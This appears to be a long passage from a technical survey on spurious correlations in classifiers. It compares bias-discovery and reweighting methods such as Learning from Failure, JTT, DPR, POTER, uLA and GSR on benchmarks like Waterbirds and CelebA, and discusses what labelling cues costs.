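For ordinary photographs, PEEL needs an image generator. Alavi first tried an editor that redraws the whole picture from a written instruction. It altered the bird or car itself in 75–81% of the edits. Even among the edits that passed the automatic check, 39–81% had a damaged object, depending on the data set.

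An editor that redraws only the area outside the object almost completely solved this problem, but it often left the bias cue unchanged. In the main tests, only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. In a pilot test on Waterbirds, the checking model marked 92.5% of the edits as successful, but only about half had produced the requested background. None of the editors Alavi tried could reliably add or remove a watermark.

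Generated edits did worse than exact ones because so many of them failed, leaving the bias cue still predictive of the label in the retraining data. In one run on UrbanCars, a background gap of 12 points remained. The gap for the second object shrank to about 3 points, mainly because redrawing the background also removed or replaced that object.

Gender in CelebA is harder still, because it is not a separate part of the image. In one run, the audit discarded the edit for "a man" because it appeared to change the hair colour or the person in 11 of 33 examples. Training on the two remaining edits, a beard and a sports stadium, gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.0%, compared with 43.5% for the same training without edits. In the other two runs, the audit kept no edits.

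Alavi also tried to find biases without suggestions, by training a second network to produce edits that would change the classifier's prediction. This network covered most of each cat or dog picture with stripes and blotches, and CLIP accepted about three-quarters of the results as still showing the right animal. When Alavi replaced CLIP with a perfect check, the second network found almost no useful edits. It never learned to swap a whole background, even though this simple change affected many predictions.

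### Why a list of biases is never complete

The training data alone cannot establish which cue is the bias, as the diagonal set of colours and shapes showed. Alavi shows that with two labels and two cues, a classifier's accuracies under the two possible readings of the task always add up to 100% on samples where the cues disagree, so at least one of them is 50% or lower.

All the procedures for finding biases therefore rely on outside judgement. In SpRAy, a person decides which clusters make sense, and in CFKD, the teacher can recognise a smile. PEEL uses a language model to separate properties of the object from its context, and this step can fail. On CelebA, the language model classified blond hair as context, even though blond hair was what the network was supposed to recognise.

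A developer can put a limit on the errors from cues that have been tested. Alavi proves that, if the automatic check is equally likely to accept valid edits of easy and hard images, then

$$\text{error on edited images}\;\le\;\text{ordinary error}+\max_t\frac{c_t}{1-\delta_t}$$

apart from an allowance for sampling error. Here c_t is the share of predictions that accepted edits of type t change, and δ_t is an upper limit on the share of those edits that damage the task cue. On Waterbirds with watermarks, the guaranteed limit was 7.8–8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6–1.8%. The guarantee covers one edit at a time, and only the types of edit that the developer thought to test.

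A search through a model's errors can miss even a well-known bias. Models trained on MultiNLI tend to predict that one sentence follows from another if the two share most of their words. In Alavi's experiment, BERT was right on only 20% of the pairs designed to expose this mistake. The search through its errors produced mostly descriptions of writing style and never suggested word overlap, because its word statistics treated each sentence separately and the language model given the pairs did not identify how the two sentences in a pair were related.

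## Weights taken from a deliberately biased model

Developers can also set weights without knowing what the bias is. If a network relies on a bias cue, many of the training samples it gets wrong will be bias-conflicting, so its errors can replace bias labels. In the usual design, one network, the *biased model*, learns the bias cue as strongly as possible, and its errors determine the sample weights for a second network, the *final model*. Mucsányi and colleagues class this as "be different" supervision, which forces the final model to differ from a deliberately biased one.

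### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues based their method, Learning from Failure, on how the loss changes during training. When colour was the bias cue for handwritten digits, the loss on bias-aligned samples quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting samples rose at first and began to fall only once the loss on bias-aligned samples was near zero.

The method trains both networks side by side on the same batches. The biased model uses the *generalised cross-entropy* loss:

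$$\mathrm{GCE}(p)=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, and q is a constant between 0 and 1. As q approaches zero, the formula becomes −ln p, the ordinary cross-entropy loss. For larger q, the gradient is p^q times the cross-entropy gradient. When q is 0.7, a sample with a p of 0.99 keeps 99% of its gradient, while a sample with a p of 0.05 keeps only 12%. Training therefore puts relatively more weight on samples the network already gets right. Early in training most of these are bias-aligned, so the network's bias grows stronger.

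The final model uses ordinary cross-entropy with the weight

$$W=\frac{L_B}{L_B+L_D}$$

where L_B is the biased model's cross-entropy loss on the sample and L_D is the final model's. Suppose the two networks give these probabilities to the correct shape early in training:

| Picture | p, biased model | p, final model | L_B | L_D | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle (easy) | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
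| Red square (hard) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The square gets 28 times the weight of the circle. If all 1,200 pictures in the grid of colours and shapes had one of these two weights, the 12 bias-conflicting ones would make up 22% of the total weight instead of 1%. Later, once the final model gives each picture's label a probability of 0.99, the ratio shrinks to about 2, with a weight of almost 1 for the square and 0.50 for the circle.

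The next table gives accuracy on a test set of coloured digits in which colour and digit are uncorrelated. Only Group DRO had bias labels.

| Bias-aligned share of training data | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |

When Nam and colleagues trained the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy instead of the special loss, accuracy at 99% was 49.9%, no better than with ordinary training. An ordinary network had partly learned the digits and got 45% of the bias-conflicting test samples right, while the network with the special loss was close to random guessing on them. The ordinary network's errors therefore did not reliably identify the bias-conflicting samples.

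Learning from Failure also helped on photographs. On CelebA, with hair colour as the label, it raised accuracy averaged over balanced groups from 70.3% to 84.2%, compared with 85.4% for Group DRO. Nam and colleagues also tested it on photographs they collected of six actions, such as climbing and fishing. The training set showed each action only in its typical setting, and the test set only in other settings. Accuracy rose from 51.9% to 63.0%, although the training set contained no clearly bias-conflicting images. Nam and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra weight on relatively hard images.

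### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, obtained the weights with ordinary training alone. Their method, JTT, has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of epochs, T.
2. Collect the training samples it gets wrong. These form the *error set*.
3. Train a second network on all the data, with each sample in the error set repeated λ times.

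The first network stops training early because it would otherwise memorise the rare samples, leaving the error set empty. Liu and colleagues chose T and λ using a validation set with bias labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
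| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. Its average accuracy was lower than the best method's on every data set, by a mean of 4.2 points. The CivilComments result is weak evidence that the error set helps, because balancing the classes alone does about as well as Group DRO there, as Liu and colleagues note.

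The error set was far from a clean list of bias-conflicting samples. Liu and colleagues report how much more common each Waterbirds group was in the error set than in the training data, which gives roughly these shares:

| Group | Share of training data | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 1% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 27% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 19% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 53% |

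More than half of the error set was bias-aligned. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network got many waterbirds on water wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. Up-weighting these images still helped, since worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% without it. Part of JTT's benefit on Waterbirds therefore seems to come from balancing the classes. The choice of individual images hardly mattered, since accuracy was still 86% when Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group.

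The length of the first stage, T, mattered more. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when T was between 40 and 60 epochs and worse outside that range. Updating the error set during the second stage could also lower worst-group accuracy, which was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs and 88.6% with updates every 50. Liu and colleagues could not explain why a fixed set works better.

### Sampling by the probability of disagreement

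JTT treats every error alike and leaves the size of the weight to tuning. Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, derive a separate weight for each sample. Their method, DPR, compares the average loss on bias-aligned samples with the average loss on bias-conflicting samples, and tries to minimise whichever is larger. Assuming that the bias-conflicting loss is larger, only the bias-conflicting samples count. Without bias labels, the method estimates how likely a sample is to be one of them by the probability that the biased model disagrees with its label. It draws sample i with probability

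$$r_i=\frac{1-p_i}{\sum_j (1-p_j)}$$

where p_i is the probability that the biased model gives to the correct label. Han and colleagues train the biased model with generalised cross-entropy, compute these values once, and then continue training the same network on the resampled data. Starting from the biased model makes the assumption about the losses true at first, but the sampling does not change if it later becomes false.

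The result depends heavily on how confident the biased model is. In the grid of colours and shapes, if p is 0.05 for the 12 bias-conflicting pictures, their share of the draws is 9% when p is 0.9 for the other pictures, 49% when it is 0.99, and 91% when it is 0.999. Han and colleagues therefore divide the biased model's scores by an adjustable constant before computing p.

They also prove an upper bound on the gap between the two groups' expected losses. One term of the bound is C√(8 ln(2/δ)/n), where C is the largest possible loss, n is the size of the smaller group and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For 12 bias-conflicting pictures and 95% confidence, this term is 1.57C. The gap can never exceed C, so the bound is uninformative for a group this small.

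DPR did well even with very few bias-conflicting samples. On coloured digits with 99.5% bias-aligned samples, it reached 97.5% accuracy, compared with 85.8% for JTT. These figures are not comparable with the 63.4% for Learning from Failure, because ordinary training already reached 60.9% with the network used here. On a set of faces labelled young or old, where only 0.5% of the training images broke the usual pairing of age and gender, DPR raised accuracy on bias-conflicting faces from 55.9% to 76.8%.

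### Matching features within each class

*Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification* (Zhao, Li and Zhang, 2025; accepted at ICML 2026) uses the biased model's internal features instead of its errors. A bias cue cannot help predict the label if it has the same distribution in every class. In the Waterbirds training set, 26% of images have a water background, but the share is 95% for waterbirds and 5% for landbirds. Weighting the images so that the share is 26% in both classes removes the correlation.

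Nobody has labelled the background, so the method matches features. For each class k, it looks for weights w that minimise

$$\lVert \mu_k(w)-\mu\rVert^2+d\bigl(C_k(w),\,C\bigr)$$

where μ and C are the mean and covariance of the features over all training samples, μ_k(w) and C_k(w) are the weighted versions for class k, and d is a distance between covariances. The weights in each class add up to one, which also balances the classes.

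The features must mainly reflect the bias cue, because matching would otherwise balance away the task cue too. Zhao and colleagues trained the feature network on a random subset of the data and found that 30–50% worked best. With all the data, the network overfitted and its features reflected the bias less.

Matching means and covariances is exact only if the features follow a bell-shaped distribution. In *Fine-Grained Bias Exploration and Mitigation for Group-Robust Classification* (Zhao, Zhang and Li, 2025), the same researchers replace this step with estimated groups:

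1. Train a network on a random 10% of the data.
2. In each class, keep the half of the samples that it classifies most confidently. Most of these should be bias-aligned.
3. Train a new network on these samples, and repeat steps 2 and 3 up to three times.
4. Use the last network's predictions as bias labels. If it calls a waterbird a landbird, the image counts as a waterbird with the landbirds' usual background.

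The method then divides each estimated bias value's share of the whole data set by its share of the class. This is the reweighing formula of Kamiran and Calders, with estimated bias labels in place of true ones. The published formula for a single sample divides by the group's size again, so taken literally it gives small groups more than a balanced share.

The first three columns below give worst-group accuracy, and the last gives accuracy on coloured digits with 99.5% bias-aligned training samples.

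| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 35.2% |
| Distribution balancing | 90.5% | 85.3% | 75.0% | 83.2% |
| Finer-grained version | 90.6% | 89.2% | 78.5% | 89.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 73.7% | 63.1% |

Neither new method used bias labels, even for tuning. But the figures for ordinary training and Group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA are identical to those Liu and colleagues reported, so the networks may not all have been trained in the same way.

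Group DRO reached 88.5% on Waterbirds with the estimated labels, compared with 91.4% with the true labels. The finer-grained version assumes that there are as many bias values as classes and that each class has its own dominant value. Zhao and colleagues warn that it may work less well on data such as CelebA, which has only one rare group.

### Weights from optimal transport

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) reweight training samples without a biased model in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. Their method, POTER, compares the training data with a small reference set consisting mainly of bias-conflicting images. It requires someone to name the bias, because the reference set is built from validation images with bias labels.

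*Optimal transport* is the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Here, the cost of moving weight from a training image to a reference image is the squared distance between their features, which come from a network that has not trained on the task. The calculation gives each training image a number f_i, the rate at which the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. Images similar to the reference set have a low f_i. The weights are

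$$w_i=\frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where a smaller τ makes them more unequal. If one image's f is lower than another's by 2τ, its weight is e², or 7.4, times as large. The method compares only images with the same label. Otherwise, a common waterbird on water could match a rare landbird on water because of the shared background.

Equal weighting would give every image a weight of 1. On Waterbirds, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land, 6.3 for landbirds on water, 1.9 for waterbirds on water and 0.3 for landbirds on land. Weights also varied within groups. A waterbird in front of both land and water got more weight than one on open water. Worst-group accuracy was 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA.

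### Blurring the training images

JTT has to stop training the first network before it memorises the rare samples. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead looks for signs of memorisation in a fully trained network. Kumar reasons that the network classifies bias-aligned samples by a shared rule but fits the others one by one, which makes its predictions for those others fragile. Kumar therefore blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. He then splits each class into flagged and unflagged groups and trains a new network, sampling all the groups equally often.

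On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for 71% of landbirds on water and 70% of waterbirds on land, compared with 7% of landbirds on land and 4% of waterbirds on water. Because the bias-aligned groups are much larger, only 169 of the 462 flagged images were bias-conflicting. Even so, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using true bias labels to form the groups gave 85.8%.

The method needs no bias labels and no stopping point, but the evidence comes from one data set and one random seed. Kumar did not test other strengths of blur. A blur that hides the bird and leaves the background visible suits Waterbirds, but it might not work when the bias cue is a fine detail, such as a small watermark.

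### When the bias is not learned first

Learning from Failure, JTT and DPR all assume that the network learns the bias cue before the task cue. According to *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023), Nam and colleagues hold that a bias does harm only if it is easier to learn than the task. They say their method requires a human to answer one yes-or-no question, whether the bias is easier to learn. But they checked this by comparing the losses of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples, which requires bias labels.

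The assumption fails when the task cue is easier to learn than the bias. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) describes a dataset in which the source of an X-ray was correlated with whether the patient had pneumonia. A network trained to recognise pneumonia quickly learned to use the source, but one trained to recognise the source showed almost no sign of using the pneumonia. In the second case there is no bias to correct, but a weighting method would still up-weight whatever its deliberately biased model got wrong, such as blurred or unusual images.

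When the data contain several biases, a model may learn some more easily than others. On UrbanCars, JTT reduced either the background bias or the object bias, depending on whether its first stage lasted one epoch or two. Han and colleagues used pictures that combine a digit, a letter, a piece of clothing and a Japanese character, each in its own colour. The digit is the label, and each of the seven other cues matched it in 90% of the training pictures. JTT reached 25.3%, compared with 25.2% for ordinary training and 62.2% for DPR.

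Wrong labels are a problem even when the network learns the bias first. A network that relies on colour can't distinguish a red circle mislabelled "square" from a real red square, so both get the same large weight. If 1% of the bias-aligned pictures in the grid had wrong labels, there would be about as many mislabelled pictures as bias-conflicting ones, and about half of the up-weighted pictures would be labelled with the wrong shape.

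Jo and colleagues tested this by flipping labels in the Waterbirds training set. With 10% of the labels wrong, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 58.7% for AFR, which retrains the last layer with more weight on samples that a first network does poorly on. Group DRO, which also relies on the loss, fell from 90.6% to 72.9% despite having true bias labels. POTER fell only from 90.9% to 89.4%, and still reached 85.3% with 30% of the labels wrong. A mislabelled landbird on land does not resemble the reference images of waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight. However, the reference set had correct labels, which gave POTER information that a loss cannot provide.

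The third failure occurs when the biased model memorises the bias-conflicting training samples. Its loss on them is then as low as on the others, so the weights no longer distinguish them. Hu, Tu and Sang (2023), in *Echoes*, trained biased models on UrbanCars and on a version of CelebA with two biases, gender and age. The error rate on bias-conflicting training samples fell steadily over 30 epochs, with both generalised cross-entropy and the ordinary loss. Stopping after an epoch or two doesn't fully solve the problem, because the network still makes errors on bias-aligned samples at that stage. In the grid, an error rate of 5% on those would add 59 false alarms to the 12 bias-conflicting pictures.

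Echoes, the method Hu and colleagues propose, trains the biased model to ignore the samples it gets wrong. After each epoch, it halves the weight of every such sample, but only in classes the model has already learned fairly well. The final model uses the inverse of these weights, adjusted to balance the classes. A sample whose weight is halved six times has a weight of 1/64 in the biased model and, before the adjustment, 64 in the final model.

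On the CelebA task of recognising smiles, Echoes raised worst-group accuracy from 36.0% to 58.7%, but average accuracy over the groups fell from 76.0% to 69.5%. Learning from Failure reached 35.5% on the worst group and JTT 38.7%. Memorisation by the biased model may not fully explain these two low scores, because Group DRO reached only 37.9% even with true bias labels. Hu and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs and evaluated it after the last epoch, and even correct sample weights can lose their effect on the final model when training is that long.

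### What the weights reveal about the bias

All these methods give each sample a weight but do not identify a cue. Nam and colleagues suggest that people could find unknown biases by looking at the hardest samples. They acknowledge that it is hard to judge whether the method has reduced a risk when nobody has identified the bias.

A quick look at JTT's error set on Waterbirds could be misleading. About 80% of its images have a water background, and the largest group is waterbirds on water, so the set as a whole does not suggest that the network confuses birds with backgrounds. The pattern appears only within each class. Nearly all the landbirds in the error set are on water, and about 26% of the waterbirds are on land, compared with 5% in each case in the training data. A person without bias labels would have to notice the background and then count how often it occurs in both the error set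 and the rest of the class.

A large weight also depends on the biased model, which may differ from the model a developer wants to correct. Generalised cross-entropy exaggerates whatever the network learns first. On the coloured digits, it produced a network that relied on colour alone, while ordinary training produced one that had also partly learned the digits. If a network has several biases, the weight combines them into one number. A picture that conflicts with a strong bias can have the same weight as a picture with a wrong label.

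## The cost of labelling every cue

With a label for every cue, a developer could tell those two pictures apart. Counting which cues occur together is quick once the labels exist, so nearly all the work is in labelling. Mucsányi and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that labels are available for all possible cues. The counts are also reliable only if the labellers missed nothing.

### How fast the combinations multiply

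If every image has k cues with two values each, such as "person" and "no person", n images need n × k labels. Doubling the number of cues therefore doubles the work. The number of combinations of values grows much faster, because each new cue doubles it.

| Two-valued cues | Answers for 100,000 images | Combinations per class |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300,000 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 million | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2 million | 1,048,576 |
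| 80 | 8 million | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

With 20 cues, even 100,000 images of a single class would leave more than 90% of the combinations empty. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) also point out, in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, that no realistic sample of natural data covers every combination. Even if every cue were labelled, many combinations would therefore have no samples to up-weight.

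A developer can consider only pairs of categories. COCO's 80 object categories make 80 × 79 = 6,320 ordered pairs. The order matters because a classifier may use people to recognise skis but not the reverse. Adding the 91 kinds of background in COCO-Stuff raises the number to 29,070, which still leaves out texture, pose, lighting and camera angle.

### What the labels for COCO took

Lin and colleagues considered asking workers 91 yes-or-no questions about each COCO image, one per category, but decided it would cost too much. For 328,000 images, that is about 30 million questions, even with one worker per image. Instead, they grouped the categories into 11 broader ones, so that a worker who saw no animals could skip cats, dogs and every other animal at once.

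Eight workers looked at each image, and a category counted as present if any of them marked it. This stage took about 20,000 hours, or 27 seconds per worker per image. Marking the individual objects took another 10,000 hours, and drawing their outlines took over 22 hours per 1,000 objects. The whole project took more than 70,000 hours. A bias label such as "person" needs no outline, but the later stages also removed categories that the first had wrongly marked as present.

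*Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) reports what similar work cost. In January 2022, the project paid workers $8,280 to relabel the object categories in 82,783 COCO images and paid Amazon a $1,656 platform fee, a total of 12 cents per image with one worker on each. It rejected batches in which a worker found less than a third of the known categories on average, so an accepted batch could still miss many. At the same rate, eight workers per image would have cost about $79,000.

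### How LVIS avoided exhaustive labelling

Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, planned to label more than 1,000 categories in 164,000 of COCO's images. Checking every category in every image would have meant at least 164 million decisions. They treated each category as a small data set of its own:

1. Workers name the objects they see in an image. If two separate rounds of workers name the same category, the image joins that category's positive set, which can contain at most 1% of all images.
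2. Other workers mark every object of the category in those images.
3. For the negative set, up to five workers check randomly chosen other images. If any of them sees the category, the image is dropped. This continues until the negative set also reaches 1% of all images.

Each category therefore has a known status in at most 2% of the images, so labelling takes about 3.3 million decisions instead of 164 million. In all other images, a missing label means "unknown" rather than "absent".

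This is enough to test an object detector, but it makes co-occurrence counts much harder to use. If half the images showed no people, the negative set for "person" would contain 2% of those. If 29 images showed skis without a person, fewer than one, on average, would have a confirmed "no person" label. COCO's own labels supply the missing labels for people, but not for most LVIS categories.

The list of categories also kept growing. Gupta and colleagues found 977 categories in the first 5,000 images. The first release had 1,230 categories in 82,000 images, even though the team had checked an initial batch of categories for visual consistency and removed about 18% of them.

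### What a missing label does

If 2% of COCO's 2,180 training images of skis with a person lack the "person" label, about 44 of them join the 29 that truly have no person. A developer who up-weights skis without a person would then up-weight 73 images, and 60% of these would be the wrong ones. In general, the wrong share is

$$\frac{m\,N_{\text{with}}}{m\,N_{\text{with}}+N_{\text{without}}}$$

where m is the share of missing labels and the two N are the true numbers of images with and without the bias cue. Even if m is only 1%, 43% of the up-weighted images are wrong. Keeping the wrong share below 10% would require m to be under 0.15%.

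Lin and colleagues estimate that their eight workers found over 99% of the categories present. The rate may be higher for people on skis, because a skier is usually easier to see than a cup in the background.

Missing labels also reduce the weight. With 44 labels missing, the counts become 2,136 and 73, and the square-root rule of Singh and colleagues gives a weight of 5.4 instead of 8.7. Up-weighting then raises the share of the ski images' total weight held by images that truly have no person from 1.3% to 6%, instead of the 10% it would reach with complete labels.

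### Methods that claim to need no bias labels

Group DRO needs a bias label for every training image, which for CelebA means 162,770 labels. Methods such as JTT need bias labels only for a validation set, to choose their settings. But Tsirigotis and colleagues point to earlier results in which the accuracy of many such methods fell severely without these validation labels.

On Waterbirds, these validation labels can matter as much as the training method. In the results that Tsirigotis and colleagues collected, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% without bias labels and 86.7% with bias labels used for model selection. JTT, with the same use of labels, had 86.0%.

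Many of these methods also assume that every combination of label and bias occurs in training. To test this, Tsirigotis and colleagues used photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects. The label was the object's shape, and each shape appeared in only some of six colours during training. With three colours per shape, half the combinations in the test were new. Ordinary training reached 47.7% accuracy on the test images, JTT 48.9% and Group DRO 46.0%. Bias labels could not help Group DRO here because the validation set was missing the same combinations as the training set.

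Their own method, uLA, uses no bias labels at any stage. It first trains a network on the images without class labels, then adds a simple linear classifier that predicts the class. This classifier tends to pick up the bias, so its prediction b can stand in for the missing bias label. While the final network trains, its score for each label y gets an extra term:

$$\text{score}(y)+\eta\,\ln P(y\mid b)$$

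Here η sets the strength of the correction, and P(y|b) is the share of label y among training samples with prediction b. Suppose that, in the grid of colours and shapes, the linear classifier predicts "circle" for every red object. With η at one, the correct label loses only 0.01 for a red circle, because 99% of red objects are circles, but it loses 5.3 for a red square, so the network has to find strong evidence for "square" in the shape. After training, the network makes predictions without the extra term. The linear classifier's predictions also define the groups used to choose settings.

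With three colours per shape, uLA got 80.5% on the robot-arm test, mainly because of the training without class labels. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA.

Newer methods often still use some bias labels. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a network's features without them, but uses validation data with bias labels to fit the last layer, tune it and choose the final model.

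### How far a few labels go

*Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a small set of images with bias labels to predict the bias labels of all the others. The method, SSA, trains a network to recognise the bias cue, such as gender, using the labelled images and the network's own confident predictions on unlabelled ones. Because predictions become confident for common groups first, SSA sets a separate confidence threshold for each group, so that all groups contribute about equally. Group DRO then trains the final classifier with the predicted labels.

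The next table shows worst-group accuracy when SSA and JTT had only part of the usual validation labels.

| Share of validation labels | Waterbirds, SSA | Waterbirds, JTT | CelebA, SSA | CelebA, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.0% | 86.7% | 89.8% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 88.9% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 81.1% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 86.9% | 90.0% | 81.1% |
| 5% | 87.1% | 76.0% | 86.7% | 82.2% |

On Waterbirds, the 10% setting left 58 labelled images to train the predictor, six of them from the rarest group. On CelebA, 5% of the validation set is 993 images. In the same tests, Group DRO reached 88.5% on CelebA using true labels for all 182,637 training and validation images.

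With 5% of the validation set, the predictor recognised 75.7% of blond men as men and 92.7% of blonde women as women. If these rates hold for the whole training set, about 1,050 blond men were labelled correctly and about 1,670 blonde women were labelled as men, so more than 60% of those labelled as blond men were women. Worst-group accuracy was still 86.7%, probably because men made up 39% of those labelled as blond men, compared with 6% of all blond people, so giving these images more weight still weakened the correlation. The same reasoning applies to the ski images with missing labels.

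Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, use the labelled images to choose weights for unlabelled ones. Their method, GSR, works as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on 90% of the training data.
2. Retrain its last layer on the other 10%, with equal weights at first.
3. For each image in that 10%, estimate how a slightly larger weight would change the loss on a labelled set, with more emphasis on the groups that have a high loss.
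4. Raise the weights of images that would lower this loss, reduce the others, and return to step 2.

The estimate in step 3 is called an influence function:

$$I_i=-\,g_L^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

Here g_i is the gradient of image i's loss, g_L is the gradient of the loss on the labelled set, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. If I_i is negative, giving image i more weight should lower the loss on the labelled set. Storing H for a whole ResNet-50 would take about two petabytes, but the calculation is easy for the last layer alone. The reweighting took less than five minutes on Waterbirds.

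Half the labelled validation images guide the weights and the other half select the final model, because using the same images for both leads to overfitting. Averaged over four data sets, GSR's worst-group accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 81.5% for DFR with the same number of labels and 82.0% for Group DRO with many more labels. GSR also lost little accuracy when up to 40% of the reweighted images had wrong class labels. Qiao and colleagues conclude that a developer with a limited budget should spend more of it on the quality of the small labelled set. They did not test how small that set could be. On Waterbirds it had 600 images, more than the 479 that were reweighted.

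In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tried to get DFR's benefits without labelled groups. Their simplest method retrains the last layer on held-out data that is balanced only by class. A second method, SELF, adjusts the last layer using images on which the finished network and an earlier version of it disagree. SELF still needs bias labels to choose its settings, but 1% of the usual number was enough.

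The next table combines worst-group accuracies from these papers, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Bias labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| SSA | Validation set, to predict the rest | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| GSR | Validation set, to choose weights | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% |
| DFR | Validation set, to retrain the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
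| SELF | Validation set, for settings only | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% |
| JTT | Validation set, for settings only | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| uLA | None | 86.1% | 86.5% | – |
| Class-balanced last layer | None | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% |
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |

The class-balanced method's 92.6% on Waterbirds depended partly on an indirect use of bias labels. The method used half the validation set for retraining, and the makers of Waterbirds had balanced that set so that each type of bird appeared equally often on land and on water. On CelebA and MultiNLI, where the validation set is as unbalanced as the training set, the method did much worse than DFR. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) varied the balance and found significant gains over ordinary training only when the retraining data had a larger share of rare groups than the original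 data. It concludes that DFR is probably the upper limit for last-layer retraining without bias labels.

### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, can answer a question such as "Is there a person in this picture?" without labelled examples. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per image, using one to label a single cue in the 82,783 COCO images would cost $83. Labelling very large collections this way is still expensive, and Girrbach and colleagues used a cheaper classifier for most of LAION-400M.

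A labeller that is 97% accurate can still pick mostly the wrong images to up-weight. Suppose it is 97% accurate both on ski images with a person and on those without. It would wrongly mark 65 of the 2,180 images with a person as having none, and correctly mark 28 of the 29 without one. About 70% of the images it picked for up-weighting would actually show a person. A developer should therefore ask for error rates within each group, as in the tests of SSA, rather than one average.

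The images to up-weight are few enough for a person to check. At 12 cents each, reviewing all 93 would cost about $11. But this review would miss images that the labeller wrongly put in the common group. That error is more likely if the labeller has the same bias as the model under study. For example, a labeller that associates skis with people could mark a person as present in a photo that has only skis, which would remove one of the most useful training images from the rare group.

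These models can also have trouble classifying backgrounds, as they did in Alavi's tests with edited bird pictures. Some images have no clear background label, such as one showing a bird in front of both land and water.

A bigger limitation is that someone has to name the cue first. A developer can easily ask about people or snow, but not about the slight tint that one hospital's equipment gives its images. Asking a model to suggest the cue is unreliable, since human reviewers rejected most of the cues that GPT-4o proposed for its own errors. Methods such as uLA avoid the problem because they don't require naming the bias, but the developer then doesn't learn what the bias was.

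### Labelling in advance or after training

A developer can label every cue before training, or first train a model, find out which cues it relies on, and label only those. Suppose there are 100,000 training images. At 12 cents per image, labelling all of COCO's object categories with one worker per image would cost $12,000. With the second approach, the developer would label the same categories in only 2,000 test images, for $240, and use them to look for learned biases. Labelling one learned bias in all the training images would then cost $1,000 if each yes-or-no answer costs one cent.

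With three learned biases, the total is $3,240. Labelling everything in advance is cheaper only with twelve or more learned biases, because a worker already looking at an image can answer many questions at little extra cost. If 1,000 labels per cue are enough to predict the rest, as they nearly were for gender in CelebA, labelling three biases adds only $30 to the $240.

The test images need careful selection. If a rare combination occurs in 1% of images, a random sample of 2,000 contains about 20 examples, and an accuracy of 50% on those 20 has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Co-occurrence counts from machine-made labels can help find more examples, which a person can then check.

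Labelling after training also takes more rounds, because correcting one bias can increase a model's reliance on another, so the developer has to test again after each correction. The developer can reuse the test labels, so a new round requires only labels for any newly found bias and another training run.

Advance labelling makes more sense for a public data set like COCO, because many teams will use it to train models with different biases. It is also safer when a mistake would be serious and there is no time for several rounds. But it covers only the cues on the list, and the $12,000 in this example pays only for labelling objects.

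Some cues are hard to label mainly for reasons other than money. Tsirigotis and colleagues note that privacy concerns can make sensitive labels unavailable, and that human labellers may be biased themselves. A hospital might be unable to record the ethnicity of every patient in its training data, but could ask a few hundred volunteers for theirs to build a test set. The test set could show whether the model makes more mistakes for some groups than for others, but it would not provide weights for the training images.
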